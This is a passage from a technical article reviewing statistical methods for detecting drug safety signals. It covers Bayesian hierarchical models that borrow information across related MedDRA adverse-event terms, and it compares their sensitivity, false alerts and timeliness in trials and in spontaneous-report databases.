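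The Berrys' model ignores how long each patient was in the trial. Suppose an event affects about 10% of patients a year whether or not they are treated, and treated patients stay for two years on average but controls for only one. Nearly twice as many treated patients will have had the event. To account for time in the trial, Xia, Ma and Carlin (2011), in *Bayesian hierarchical modeling for detecting safety signals in clinical trials*, replaced the model's binomial distribution with a Poisson distribution for events per patient-year. Their version still counts each type of event at most once per patient, and it assumes that risk is constant over time, which is a poor description of a reaction that usually comes in the first few days.

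A safety team needs a cut-off to decide whether a probability such as 0.58 or 0.98 warrants an alert. Xia and colleagues chose one by simulating trials in which they knew the true effects. The right cut-off depends on the number and size of real effects assumed in the simulation, and on whether the model includes the point mass. Carragher (2015), in *A Comparison of Some Methods for Detection of Safety Signals in Randomised Controlled Trials*, applied a 95% cut-off to both versions of the model in 500 simulated trials with 450 patients per group. The version with the point mass raised 9 false alerts and missed 197 of 4,500 real effects, while the version without it raised 582 false alerts and missed 8 real effects.

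### Several trials at once

Companies applying for approval of a drug usually have several trials of it and often combine the patients into one group, which can mislead if the trials differ. In *A Bayesian meta-analytic approach for safety signal detection in randomized clinical trials*, Odani, Fukimbara and Sato, from Ono Pharmaceutical and Kyoto University, added a fourth level to the Berrys' model so that the drug's effect on an event could vary between trials.

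They applied it to three 12-week trials of tadalafil for urinary symptoms caused by an enlarged prostate. The trials had 601 patients on the drug and 598 on placebo, who reported 193 preferred terms in 22 system organ classes. In the version without a point mass, pooling made large changes to the estimates:

- Muscle pain, with 11 cases on the drug and 1 on placebo, has a raw odds ratio of about 11. The model reduced it to 3.4, and still ranked it first.
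- Pharyngitis (5 cases against 1) fell from 5.0 to 1.3 and dropped out of the top ten.
- Back pain (10 against 6) rose from 1.7 to 2.0 and took third place, because most other musculoskeletal events were also more common on the drug.
- Periarthritis, an inflammation around a joint, had 2 cases against 0 and came ninth. Cataract had 3 against 0 and was not in the top ten, although Fisher's test had ranked it seventh.

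A ranking can't show which of these events the drug causes, so Odani and colleagues also ran a simulation. Each of the 1,000 runs had three trials, with 150, 150 and 300 patients per group, and the same 193 events. The drug raised the risk of six events by five percentage points. Five were in one system organ class, modelled on the musculoskeletal class, and the sixth was alone in another.

Odani and colleagues report the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alerts that are false, and the sensitivity, which they call power. They give sensitivity for all six affected events and for the five in one class. Subtraction gives the sensitivity for the remaining event to within about six percentage points.

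| Rule | False discovery rate | Sensitivity, all six | Sensitivity, five in one class | Sensitivity, lone event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's test, *p* below 0.05 | 56% | 86% | 89% | about 71% |
| Grouped model, probability above 0.8 | 41% | 88% | 96% | about 48% |
| Grouped model, probability above 0.9 | 6% | 63% | 75% | about 3% |

At the 0.8 threshold, the model appears to beat Fisher's test on both measures, but it detected more of the effects that occurred in a group and fewer of those that occurred alone. At 0.9, the threshold that Odani and colleagues suggest for data like theirs, it almost never detected an effect that occurred alone. Stein, as well as Efron and Morris, described this danger to outliers, and here it is large. A safety team that adopted the 0.9 rule would need another way to detect a harm when no other event in its group is elevated.

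Borrowing also increased false alerts for harmless events in the same class as harmful ones. Within the affected class, 17% of the model's alerts at the 0.8 threshold were false, compared with 9% for Fisher's test. The model's overall rate was lower only because it raised fewer false alerts in the classes the drug did not affect.

Even the model's overall advantage is doubtful. Odani and colleagues used a two-sided Fisher's test, which flags events that are significantly rarer or more common on the drug, whereas the model flags only increases. In an average run, the 187 harmless events should produce at most 4.7 apparent increases (2.5% of 187). With about 5.2 correct alerts, the false discovery rate would then be at most 48%, so the published 56% must include apparent decreases. Without them it would be about 39%, close to the model's 41%, and the two methods' overall sensitivities are almost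 equal.

The simulation is also a weak test of pooling for rare events. An increase from 5% to 10% with 600 patients per group means about 60 cases against 30, far more than the 11 against 1 for muscle pain in the real trials. When an event has that many cases, pooling it with related events helps much less.

The version with a point mass detected only about 0.1% of the real effects, even at a threshold of 0.6. The point mass alone can't be the cause, because the Berrys' original model, which also has one, found most of the effects in Carragher's simulation. A likely reason is the extra level, which let an event's log odds ratio vary between trials. The prior allowed variation of about 0.7, and the simulated effects in the main class were only about 0.75. With just three trials, the model could fit the excess as variation between trials and keep the average effect at exactly zero.

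A later paper, *Bayesian hierarchical model for safety signal detection in multiple clinical trials* (2020), combined the four levels with rates per unit of exposure. It reports that in three simulation studies, its model had better power and fewer false detections than two other models.

### Using more of the tree

These models use only two MedDRA levels, the preferred term and the system organ class. An average class now contains about a thousand preferred terms, so each group of siblings is very broad. De Abreu Nunes, Hooper and colleagues (2024) reviewed 18 grouped methods in *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection* and found only one, BAHAMA, that uses the levels in between. BAHAMA is a five-level model released in 2022 with free software.

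BAHAMA estimates an average effect and a spread for every high-level term, high-level group term and system organ class, so the estimate for an event borrows information first from the most closely related events. It can divide a term between two parents, for example giving half the weight of hepatitis B to infections and half to liver disorders. It has no point mass because adding one made the computation less stable.

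Very rare events also made the computation unstable, so BAHAMA moves a preferred term's reports up to the high-level term if there are five or fewer in both groups combined. It does the same for terms with too few siblings, and if the high-level term is still too small, the reports move up again. This keeps the data in the analysis, but the rare event loses its own estimate. In the developers' main example, a statin trial in 2,776 dialysis patients, only 574 of 2,195 preferred terms kept their own estimates. For the other three-quarters, BAHAMA is closer to complete pooling than to partial pooling.

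In this example, patients on the statin had 91 episodes of pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 43 on placebo. Acute pulmonary oedema, which is under the same high-level term, had 39 episodes on the statin and 24 on placebo. BAHAMA, which also used the middle levels, flagged pulmonary oedema, but a model that used only system organ classes did not.

Its largest estimated increase, for the term "discomfort", is much less convincing. There were 29 episodes on the statin and 3 on placebo, but the 29 came from only six patients. BAHAMA counts every episode, which its developers regard as an advantage over the Berrys' model, where each patient counts once. But a Poisson model treats the 29 episodes as independent, when one or two patients with a recurring complaint could account for most of them.

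The developers also simulated 72 scenarios, 500 times each. They varied the number of patients (1,000 or 2,000), the number of preferred terms (1,000 to 4,000), the average frequency of events and the size of the effect. The estimates had almost no bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 94% of the time. But they generated the data from the same hierarchy that the model assumes, with little variation within each group, so these results confirm that the software works when sibling terms are alike.

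### When siblings move in opposite directions

Odani and colleagues warn that events in the same system organ class are not always positively related. In the tadalafil trials, "white blood cell count increased" and "white blood cell count decreased" were both in the "investigations" class. Suppose a drug triples the odds of a low count and cuts the odds of a high count to a third. The two log odds ratios are equal and opposite, so they average to zero, and pooling them shrinks both estimates towards no effect.

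The grouping suits someone looking up blood tests, but a statistical model needs groups of events that a drug is likely to affect in the same direction. Odani and colleagues suggest sharing information within Standardised MedDRA Queries instead. DuMouchel (2012), in *Multivariate Bayesian Logistic Regression for Analysis of Clinical Study Safety Issues*, also set the organ classes aside and shared information among ten medically related problems across eight studies. Another method in the review by de Abreu Nunes and colleagues lets analysts link any two events and set how much information they share. All of these options require clinical judgement. Analysts should choose the groups before they see the results, so that they can't pick the ones that produce the answer they want.

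Most simulations place the real effects in tidy clusters from the start, so they provide little evidence about which groups to use. They can show how much a model gains if harms cluster by body system, and how much worse it performs on an event that doesn't fit, but not how often the harms of real drugs cluster this way. Carragher also simulated events that were unrelated to one another, and found smaller differences between the methods.

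De Abreu Nunes and colleagues add that published simulations differ too much to compare, and that 12 of the 18 methods have been evaluated only by their inventors. They found little sign that anyone uses these methods in practice, although the commercial package described in JMP's *Adverse Events Bayesian Hierarchical Model* can fit the Berrys' models and those of Xia and colleagues. They call for a large independent simulation and applications to real trials. The real trials matter more for choosing groups, particularly trials of drugs whose harms are already known, because analysts could check whether MedDRA's branches would have helped to find those harms.

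## Does grouping find signals sooner in databases of spontaneous reports?

Databases of spontaneous reports have no control groups, but they cover far more patients than trials do. Because each report has a date, researchers can replay the reports in order and check when a screening method would first have raised an alert for a harm that regulators later recognized.

Analysts can pool related terms completely, by screening the total for a whole group, or partially, by letting each term borrow from its relatives.

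### Adding up the counts

Pearson, Hauben and colleagues (*Influence of the MedDRA registered hierarchy on pharmacovigilance data mining results*, 2009) screened the FDA's reports from 2001 to 2005 for 26 drugs. They grouped events by preferred term, by high-level term and by Standardised MedDRA Query, and applied three statistical methods to each grouping, including DuMouchel's gamma-Poisson shrinker. They then counted the alerts for events that were missing from the drug's US label at approval but had some published evidence behind them. With all three methods, these alerts made up the smallest share of the total for preferred terms, a larger share for high-level terms and the largest for the queries.

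This result favours summing, but only on one measure. The share of supported alerts doesn't measure how many harms the method missed or how early it found the rest. The standard of "some published evidence" is also easy to meet, and a query that covers dozens of terms may have more chances to match a publication than a single term does. Pearson and colleagues also acknowledge that an alert for a group is medically vaguer, and that someone must then look through the group's terms to find the one responsible.

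In 2012, Hill, Hopstadius, Lerch and Norén examined whether grouping finds signals sooner, in *An Attempt to Expedite Signal Detection by Grouping Related Adverse Reaction Terms*. Their work was part of PROTECT, a European project whose studies of signal detection ran from 2009 to 2015, according to *The evolving role of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (2024). The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) cites Hill's team to support its advice that preferred terms are a good level for routine screening, in both sensitivity and precision. The guideline adds that no formally defined group, whether a high-level term or a standard query, has proved better. The cited source is a conference abstract, which is weak support for Europe-wide advice.

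Marcilly, Douze and colleagues (2020) had a similar experience. In *How to interact with medical terminologies?*, they mention separate tests in which grouping terms could produce more signals but did not necessarily produce them earlier. They suspect that their groups were too large. This is only weak confirmation, because the paper is about software for searching MedDRA and gives no figures for these tests.

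The European Medicines Agency's *PROTECT: key results and recommendations* (2016) reports that screening separately by patients' age, country or continent gave the largest improvement in precision. It also reports that the choice of alert threshold mattered much more than the choice of statistical measure, since many measures performed equally well. Any claim that a new method detects more harms therefore needs a comparison with the old method at similar numbers of false alerts, because loosening the old method's threshold would also detect more.

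### Why a group total can be slower than its parts

Summing raises both the observed and expected counts, so it can hide a drug's effect on a single event, as in the earlier example of sixteen rare events. The examples below use the gamma version of the IC and the usual alert rule.

| What the analyst counts | Observed | Expected | Lower end of IC interval | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One affected event | 4 | 0.5 | 0.43 | Yes |
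| The same event plus one unaffected neighbour | 5 | 1.5 | −0.07 | No |
| One of three equally affected events | 2 | 0.5 | −1.27 | No |
| All three affected events together | 6 | 1.5 | 0.32 | Yes |

Adding a single unaffected neighbour, with only the one report expected by chance, removes the first alert. The delay is longer in a larger group. Suppose the unaffected neighbours together have 8 reports, the number expected by chance. The group then needs 16 reports for an alert, so the affected event needs 8, twice as many as it would need alone.

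Summing helps in the last two rows, where the drug affects all three events equally and none would raise an alert alone. Whether grouping helps therefore depends on how many of the grouped events the drug affects. Analysts don't know that number in advance, and it may differ from drug to drug.

A known reaction can also hide a new one in the same group. If a drug already has hundreds of reports of colitis, any group that contains colitis will probably be permanently on alert, so it cannot produce a new alert for another reaction in the group.

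### Terms that reporters cannot tell apart

The European Medicines Agency makes an exception for preferred terms that are effectively synonyms. It treats two terms as synonyms if the person who first reports the reaction, seeing one patient and without a specialist's evaluation, might not be able to choose between them. In its guideline, the agency also limits its preference for preferred terms to routine screening and allows that other levels may suit monitoring a particular risk for a particular product.

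For example, Marcilly and colleagues list several terms that coders might use for small bleeds under the skin, including "purpuric rash" and "rash hemorrhagic". If the choice between these depends on who filled in the form, a drug that raises reports of one should raise reports of the other, and adding them up loses almost no information. But this exception covers only terms that describe the same thing, whereas the events for which partial pooling might be useful are medically distinct but likely to share a cause.

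### Borrowing between vaccine reactions

In *Identifying adverse events of vaccines using a Bayesian method*, Crooks, Prieto-Merino and Evans (2012) tried partial pooling on VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of reports. They studied gastrointestinal reactions to the 15 most commonly prescribed childhood vaccines, excluding influenza vaccines. The reports used an older WHO vocabulary instead of MedDRA, and the researchers built their own medically guided hierarchy of the reaction terms.

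An unadjusted analysis of 655 combinations of vaccine and reaction produced 132 signals. Adjusting for the patient's age and sex and for the year and country of the report reduced this to 88. Adding the hierarchical model then produced four new signals and removed three. Pooling therefore changed seven results, far fewer than adjusting for confounding did. One reason may be that these vaccines are widely used and have many reports, so pooling had little to add to most estimates.

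We can't tell from the counts whether the four new signals were real harms or the three lost signals were false alarms, so they don't establish a benefit from borrowing, though later researchers have cited this work as showing one. Models that borrow between related events have remained unusual. Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2022) proposed one for the main US database of vaccine reports in *Bayesian Learning of COVID-19 Vaccine Safety While Incorporating Adverse Events Ontology*, and wrote that all earlier analyses of COVID-19 vaccines in that database had ignored the relations between events.

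### Measuring how closely two terms are related

A team from the drug maker GSK ran a much better test in *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (Haguinet, Painter and colleagues, October 2026). They compared the standard IC with two kinds of borrowing on harms that later appeared on drug labels. One borrowed within MedDRA's high-level group terms, and the other borrowed from any term in the dictionary in proportion to its similarity in meaning.

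The second approach addresses the problem of scattered terms. In MedDRA, eyelid oedema and periorbital oedema (swelling around the eye) are far apart. So are neutropenia (a shortage of one type of white blood cell) and bone marrow failure, although both can be signs that a drug is suppressing the marrow. The second example comes from *Ontology-based Semantic Similarity Measures for Clustering Medical Concepts in Drug Safety* (Painter, Haguinet and colleagues, 2025), in which the same team describes how it chose a measure of similarity.

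They first joined MedDRA to SNOMED CT, a much larger clinical vocabulary, to obtain more links between concepts. They then scored how specific each concept is. The score, called information content, has nothing to do with the information component used in screening. Writing it as *h*:

*h* = −log[(*L*/*A* + 1) / (*T* + 1)]

*L* is the number of end points below the concept, *A* is the number of its ancestors (counting itself), and *T* is the number of end points in the whole hierarchy. The top concept has a score of zero because every end point is below it and its only ancestor is itself. A narrow concept deep in the hierarchy has a high score.

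Two terms are similar if their closest shared ancestor is nearly as specific as they are. The team used the Sokal measure:

similarity = *h*(shared ancestor) / {2[*h*(term 1) + *h*(term 2)] − 3*h*(shared ancestor)}

A term compared with itself scores 1. If two terms each have an *h* of 10 and their shared ancestor has an *h* of 9, the similarity is 9/13, or 0.69. If the ancestor is broader, with an *h* of 5, the similarity is 0.2. The measure uses only the dictionaries, so the scores are the same for any database and do not depend on which reactions patients report together.

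To check the scores, six reviewers spent 218 hours judging 6,347 terms against 12 medical conditions. They decided whether a search for reports of each condition should retrieve each term. The Sokal measure's best F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.403. A measure would score about this if it found 40% of the relevant terms and 60% of the terms it found were irrelevant. This is modest agreement, though simpler measures that count the steps between terms did worse, at 0.36 and 0.28.

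The reviewers judged whether terms were relevant to a search, but pooling depends on whether the terms are exchangeable. A search for heart attacks, for example, should retrieve terms that might describe one. Two terms are exchangeable if a drug that raises one event is likely to raise the other by a similar amount, and terms can be close in meaning without meeting this condition.

### A prior that the data can overrule

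Haguinet and colleagues estimate the IC for an event by first averaging the ICs of related events for the same drug. Each related event's weight is its similarity divided by the variance of its own IC, so events that are closer in meaning or have more reports count for more. They ignore events with a similarity of 0.3 or less.

The number of reports often affects an event's weight more than similarity does. The variance of an IC is roughly two divided by the number of reports, so in the simplest version of the formula, an event with a similarity of 0.37 and 24 reports gets nearly five times the weight of an event with a similarity of 0.95 and two reports. The team used a version that allows for real differences between the related events, which narrows this gap and widens the borrowed prior when their ICs differ.

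The relatives may still be misleading, so the team mixes the borrowed prior with a vague one:

prior = *w* × (borrowed prior) + (1 − *w*) × (vague prior)

The vague prior is a normal distribution centred on an IC of zero (no effect) with a standard deviation of 2, so ratios between about one-sixteenth and sixteen are plausible under it. The weight *w* is the similarity of the closest relative, so a similarity of 0.9 gives the borrowed evidence 90% of the starting weight. When borrowing within a high-level group term, the team fixed *w* at 0.8 and weighted the relatives only by their variances.

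Statisticians call this a robust mixture prior because the event's own reports can change *w*. Bayes' rule raises the weight of whichever part of the prior better predicted those reports. Suppose the relatives' average IC is 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and *w* starts at 90%, but the event's own reports suggest an IC of −1. If the event has many reports, and its own standard deviation is also 0.5, the weight on the relatives falls below 1%. If it has only one or two, and its standard deviation is 1.2, the weight falls only to 55%. The prior therefore gives weak protection against misleading relatives for the rarest events, which borrow the most from them.

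### The test on 69 drugs

The study covered 69 drugs that the FDA approved in 2015 and 2016 and whose labels gained new safety information within two years of launch. Using the FDA's reports from 2015 to 2019, the researchers ran each method at the end of every quarter from early 2016 on the reports available by then. They counted a preferred term as a real harm if it first appeared on a drug's label between 2016 and 2019. A method got credit for finding a harm only if its alert came before the label change.

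There were 2,337 such harms. In the table, the percentage after each method is the highest probability of the IC being below zero at which the method still raises an alert. The usual rule, which requires a 95% interval entirely above zero, corresponds to 2.5%. The paper does not report the numbers of false alerts, which are calculated here from its sensitivity and precision figures.

| Method | Sensitivity | Precision | Harms found | False alerts (approx.) |
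|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IC, 2.5% | 50.1% | 16.1% | 1,170 | 6,100 |
| Borrowing within the high-level group term, 2.5% | 55.7% | 13.9% | 1,301 | 8,100 |
| Borrowing by similarity, 2.5% | 57.0% | 14.5% | 1,332 | 7,900 |
| Standard IC, 5% | 55.6% | 14.2% | about 1,300 | 7,900 |
| Borrowing by similarity, 1% | 51.4% | 16.4% | about 1,200 | 6,100 |

At the usual threshold, borrowing by similarity found 165 harms that the standard IC missed, while the standard IC found only three that borrowing missed. But borrowing also raised about 1,800 more false alerts, or eleven for each additional harm it found. On the F1 score, which weighs sensitivity and precision equally, the standard IC was slightly ahead (0.243 against 0.231), and it stayed ahead in all 1,000 resampled versions of the reference list.

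The last two rows give a fairer comparison because they match the methods on false alerts. Relaxing the standard IC to 5% raises its false alerts to the level of borrowing by similarity. It then finds about 1,300 harms, and borrowing finds about 33 more. Tightening the borrowing method to 1% lowers its false alerts to the level of the standard IC, and it still finds about 30 more harms than the standard IC. Loosening the standard method's threshold would therefore have produced roughly four-fifths of the headline gain in sensitivity. The remaining gain in these data is small, between one and two percentage points.

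The same adjustment shrinks the gain in speed. At the usual thresholds, alerts from borrowing by similarity came an average of 1.75 quarters (about five months) earlier than those from the standard IC. Against the standard IC at 5%, the average lead was 0.39 quarters (about five weeks). Borrowing by similarity was 0.24 quarters (about three weeks) faster than borrowing within the high-level group term.

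The 1.75-quarter figure also depends on an assumption about harms that only one method found. The study ended in 2019, so the researchers set the missing detection date to the first quarter of 2020. Some of the missed harms might have raised an alert soon after that, and others might never have done so. Both methods found 1,167 of the harms, 817 of them in the same quarter.

Haguinet and colleagues chose the 1% and 5% settings after seeing the main results, and describe the comparisons at those settings as exploratory. Borrowing beats the usual IC on both sensitivity and precision only at the 1% setting, so that setting needs testing on other drugs before anyone adopts it.

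### Where the reports are fewest

The difference is larger among rare events than the average over all pairs suggests. In the gamma version of the IC, one or two reports can never raise an alert, however small the expected count, and three can do so only if the expected count is below about 0.34. The GSK team's standard IC, a closely related version, found few harms in this range.

| Method | Sensitivity, three or fewer reports | Precision, three or fewer | Sensitivity, five or fewer | Precision, five or fewer |
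|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IC, 2.5% | 10.9% | 8.9% | 24.3% | 11.4% |
| Standard IC, 5% | 20.1% | 8.3% | 32.4% | 10.1% |
| Borrowing within the high-level group term, 2.5% | 24.8% | 8.7% | 35.1% | 10.3% |
| Borrowing by similarity, 2.5% | 26.0% | 9.6% | 36.5% | 11.0% |

For pairs with three or fewer reports, borrowing by similarity more than doubled the sensitivity of the standard IC and slightly raised its precision. A looser threshold explains only part of this gain, because the standard IC at 5% found 20.1% of the harms with a precision of 8.3%, both lower than with borrowing. For pairs with up to five reports, the advantage was smaller and the standard IC had higher precision.

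This is the study's strongest evidence that related events contain useful information about a rare one, but it comes from a post hoc analysis, and about nine in ten of the alerts were still false. Most of the benefit came from MedDRA's groups. Replacing them with similarity scores added 1.2 percentage points of sensitivity and 0.9 points of precision.

Distantly related terms seem to contribute very little. Raising the similarity cut-off from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced overall sensitivity only from 57.0% to 56.0%. Borrowing also helped less as reports accumulated. In the first quarter of 2016, borrowing by similarity had a sensitivity of 53.6%, compared with 42.6% for the standard IC, but by the end of 2019 the figures were 47.9% and 44.0%.

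### Mouth ulcers

Of the examples Haguinet and colleagues describe, mouth ulceration with one drug shows the largest gain in speed. Borrowing by similarity raised an alert about two and a half years before the standard IC and five quarters before borrowing within the high-level group term.

By early 2017 the drug had 61 reports of stomatitis (inflammation of the mouth) and 38 of oral pain. Both terms are in the same high-level group as mouth ulceration and had much higher ICs than it did. The model treated this difference as a conflict between the borrowed prior and the event's own data, and probably reduced the weight on the prior. As a result, very strong evidence that the drug was harming patients' mouths supported a signal for mouth ulcers less than moderate evidence would have.

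The similarity method also gave stomatitis the most weight, but its similarity of 0.63 limited that weight. The method could also draw on terms in other groups, such as dry mouth, skin ulcer and pain in the tongue, whose ICs were only moderately higher. The closest term was aphthous ulcer, the ordinary mouth ulcer, with a similarity of 0.96. These events agreed better with the few reports of mouth ulceration, so the borrowed prior kept more of its weight and the interval became narrow enough for an alert.

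The two-and-a-half-year lead probably overstates the practical benefit. A clinician reviewing 61 reports of stomatitis would probably notice ulcers among them. Stomatitis, mouth ulceration and aphthous ulcer may also be synonyms by the European Medicines Agency's test, since a family doctor could reasonably use any of them for the same sore mouth. In that case, adding up the reports under all three terms might have revealed the signal without a model.

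The advantage of similarity scores is clearer for meningitis. Its high-level group contains infections of unspecified cause, including pneumonia and the common cold, which diluted the signal. Borrowing based on similarity scores, mainly from bacterial and aseptic meningitis, produced an alert three quarters earlier than the standard IC did.

### Ulcerative proctitis

Borrowing can also raise a false alert for one event because a neighbouring event is a real harm. In the first quarter of 2016, one drug's standard IC for ulcerative proctitis (inflammation of the rectum with ulcers) was 1.77, with a lower limit of −0.58, so there was no alert. Borrowing by similarity gave 1.84 with a lower limit of 0.25, and borrowing within the high-level group term gave 1.88 with a lower limit of 0.30. Both raised an alert, which the study counted as false because the term was not added to the drug's label.

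The estimate hardly moved, and the alert appeared because data from related events narrowed the interval. A normal prior with a mean of 1.9 and a standard deviation of 1, chosen here for illustration, shows the effect. The event's own lower limit implies a standard deviation of about 1.2. Combining the event's own data with this borrowed prior, which gets 94% of the initial weight, gives an estimate of about 1.83 and a lower limit of about 0.28, very close to the published result.

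The borrowed evidence came mainly from colitis (inflammation of the colon), which had 107 reports, an IC of 3.54 and a similarity of 0.77. Enterocolitis and intestinal obstruction also contributed. All three later appeared on the drug's label, so their high ICs were correct, and the model's only error was extending them to ulcerative proctitis.

The formula for *w* made this more likely. The closest relative was proctitis, with a similarity of 0.94, so the model placed 94% of the initial weight on the borrowed prior. But colitis, a less similar term with many more reports, had the most influence on that prior's prediction. One close relative can therefore lead the model to give a large weight to a prior based mainly on more distant terms.

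Weakly related terms caused another false alarm, for redness of the throat, which had two reports. The most influential was numbness of the mouth, which had a similarity of only 0.37 but 24 reports. Swelling of the throat, which a clinician would probably consider much closer, scored 0.26 and fell below the cut-off.

### Label changes as a test of truth

The alert for ulcerative proctitis may not have been wrong. A drug that inflames the colon might well inflame the rectum, and a company whose label already warns of colitis has little reason to add a separate term. The study can only establish that the label did not change. Even a correct alert might have been of little use, because the European Medicines Agency lets reviewers consider whether a reaction is a specific case of one already listed in the product information.

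Label wording is also partly an editorial choice. *MedDRA Labeling Groupings to Improve Safety Communication in Product Labels*, by an international expert group, reports that companies and regulators group similar reactions product by product, with no agreed conventions. A program that extracts preferred terms from labels, as the GSK team's did, will reproduce the resulting inconsistencies.

The negative examples are terms that share no high-level term with any of the newly labelled harms, whether or not they appeared on earlier versions of the label. Some reactions already known at approval therefore seem to count as false alarms. A real harm that reached the label only after 2019 could also count as one. Both problems make every method look less precise than it is.

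The same rule may favour borrowing. In Odani's simulation of clinical trials, pooling produced extra false alerts for harmless events in the same class as harmful ones. The GSK study left out terms under the same high-level term as a real harm, which removed many of the terms where this error would be most likely. But companies and regulators already use standard screening to decide which reports to read, so harms that it detects may be more likely to reach a label, which would favour the standard IC. The net effect of these biases is unclear.

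All 69 drugs had gained new safety information within two years of launch. A larger share of alerts would be false among ordinary drugs, because many of them have no new harm to find.

All five researchers work for GSK and own shares in it, and GSK paid for the study. It isn't clear that the company would profit more from one result than the other, and one of the researchers, Andrew Bate, helped develop the IC, which the new method is meant to improve. A more ordinary concern is that the inventors tested their own method, chose its settings using all the available data, and had no separate set of drugs to confirm those settings. They did report that the standard IC had the better F1 score at the usual threshold, and they call for others to repeat the work in different databases.

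## Can borrowing raise detection without raising false alarms?

The GSK team's borrowing methods found more harms than the standard IC, but most of that advantage disappeared when both raised the same number of false alerts. Whether borrowing can do better depends partly on what a safety team wants to limit: the chance of a false alert in each category, the chance of any false alert in the whole tree, or the share of alerts that are false.

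### What a team can limit

Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves, each representing an adverse event, and chance alone would give each leaf an expected 0.5 reports with a certain drug. The drug causes 50 of these events, raising the expected count for each to 2, and has no effect on the other 950. The analyst raises an alert for any leaf with at least three reports.

Under a Poisson distribution, a harmless leaf gets three or more reports 1.4% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate (type I error rate) for a single category. A leaf with a real harm gets three or more reports 32% of the time.

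The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false alert anywhere in the tree. With 950 harmless leaves, the analyst should expect about 14 false alerts, so this chance is nearly 100%. A Bonferroni correction that kept it below 5% would limit each leaf's false-alarm rate to 0.005%, which raises the alert threshold to six reports. A real harm reaches six reports 1.7% of the time, so the analyst would probably find at most one of the 50 harms.

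A threshold of three reports should produce about 16 correct alerts and 14 false ones, for a false discovery rate of about 46%.

De Abreu Nunes and colleagues explain that family-wise control suits studies in which one false finding would undermine the whole conclusion. In screening, by contrast, clinicians check each alert before anyone acts on it, and the false discovery rate describes how much of their reading would be wasted on average. But when events tend to occur together, the share of false alerts in a particular month can be far above or below that average.

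Analysts sometimes use both limits. *The real-world safety evaluation of the selective NaV1.8 inhibitor suzetrigine*, a 2026 study of reports to the FDA about a painkiller, used false discovery rate control as its main correction and Bonferroni as a stricter check.

### Why a single test cannot improve on both counts

In *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019) proved that borrowing typically cannot improve detection in a single test if the false-alarm rate must stay within a strict limit.

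Their argument treats the outside data as fixed, because researchers have them before the new trial begins. Any borrowing method is then a rule for deciding which results of the new trial count as a success. For many common kinds of data, including Poisson counts, statisticians already know the rule with the best detection at a given false-alarm rate. That rule, the uniformly most powerful test, uses only the new data, and a borrowing method with the same false-alarm rate can at best match its detection.

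Kopp-Schneider and colleagues illustrate this with a cancer drug given to 40 children. A response rate of 20% would be of no interest, and without borrowing, at least 13 children must respond for the trial to succeed. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults responded. They tried five ways of borrowing from the adults, and each lowered the bar to 11 or 12. The binomial distribution gives the consequences:

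| Responders needed | False success if the true rate is 20% | Success if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 13 (no borrowing) | 4.3% | 42% |
| 12 | 8.8% | 56% |
| 11 | 16% | 69% |

When they tightened the cut-offs to bring the false-alarm rate back below 5%, the bar returned to 13 for all five methods. These included a hierarchical model and a robust mixture prior like the GSK team's, which both borrow less when the two sources disagree, so borrowing less in that case doesn't avoid the trade-off between detection and false alarms.

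Borrowing can even make a test worse. In a deliberately extreme example, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues borrowed from a larger adult trial only if the children's response rate matched the adults' exactly. After they adjusted the cut-off, the children's trial succeeded with 12 responders and failed with 13, 14 or 15.

They recommend giving up strict control of the false-alarm rate rather than giving up borrowing. Borrowing makes the final decision more likely to be right if the outside information is accurate. They note that the FDA has acknowledged that strict control "generally limits or completely eliminates the benefits of borrowing".

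*Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues, 2025) considers trials that borrow control patients from earlier studies. If the earlier patients closely resemble the current controls, borrowing can reduce both false alarms and missed effects. If they differ greatly, the false-alarm rate can approach 100%. Strict control of the false-alarm rate has to cover both cases, because nobody knows in advance which one applies.

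They propose setting a maximum false-alarm rate above the usual one and borrowing in full until the test reaches it. This is harder with very small counts because the threshold must be a whole number of reports. For a leaf with 0.5 expected reports, the false-alarm rate is 1.4% with a threshold of three and 9.0% with a threshold of two. A 5% maximum would therefore prevent raised siblings from lowering the threshold at all.

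The right maximum depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed harm. Calderazzo and colleagues point out that a test threshold implies such a comparison. For example, raising an alert only when the probability of no harm is 2.5% or less makes sense if a false alarm is 39 times as bad as a missed harm. That may suit the approval of a new treatment, but it is a strange assumption for safety screening, where a false alarm takes some reading time and a missed harm may injure patients.

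### Why the average can improve

The proof applies to each leaf separately, with its siblings' data fixed. A team can still accept more false alarms in some branches and fewer in others, which can improve the overall result if real harms tend to occur in the same branches.

In the tree of 1,000 leaves, suppose the analyst lowers the bar where siblings have raised counts and lifts it where they are quiet:

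| Siblings | Reports needed | Harmless leaf raises an alert | Real harm raises an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 3 | 1.4% | 32% |
| Raised | 2 | 9.0% | 59% |
| Quiet | 4 | 0.2% | 14% |

If one branch in ten is raised and the harmless leaves are spread evenly, the average false-alarm rate is 0.1 × 9.0% + 0.9 × 0.2%, or about 1.1%. This is lower than the 1.4% under the fixed bar, even though the rate in raised branches is about six times as high.

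Average detection depends on where the real harms are. Suppose there are 100 branches of ten leaves, and the ten raised branches contain 40 of the 50 real harms. The expected results are:

| | Fixed bar of 3 | Bar set by siblings |
|---|---|---|
| Real harms found in raised branches (of 40) | 12.9 | 23.8 |
| Real harms found in quiet branches (of 10) | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| False alerts in raised branches (60 harmless leaves) | 0.9 | 5.4 |
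| False alerts in quiet branches (890 harmless leaves) | 12.8 | 1.6 |
| Share of all alerts that are false | 46% | 22% |

Borrowing detects nine more harms and halves the number of false alerts, so the false discovery rate falls sharply. But the tree is still almost certain to produce at least one false alert, and the false-alarm rate for a harmless leaf in a raised branch is well above the original 1.4%.

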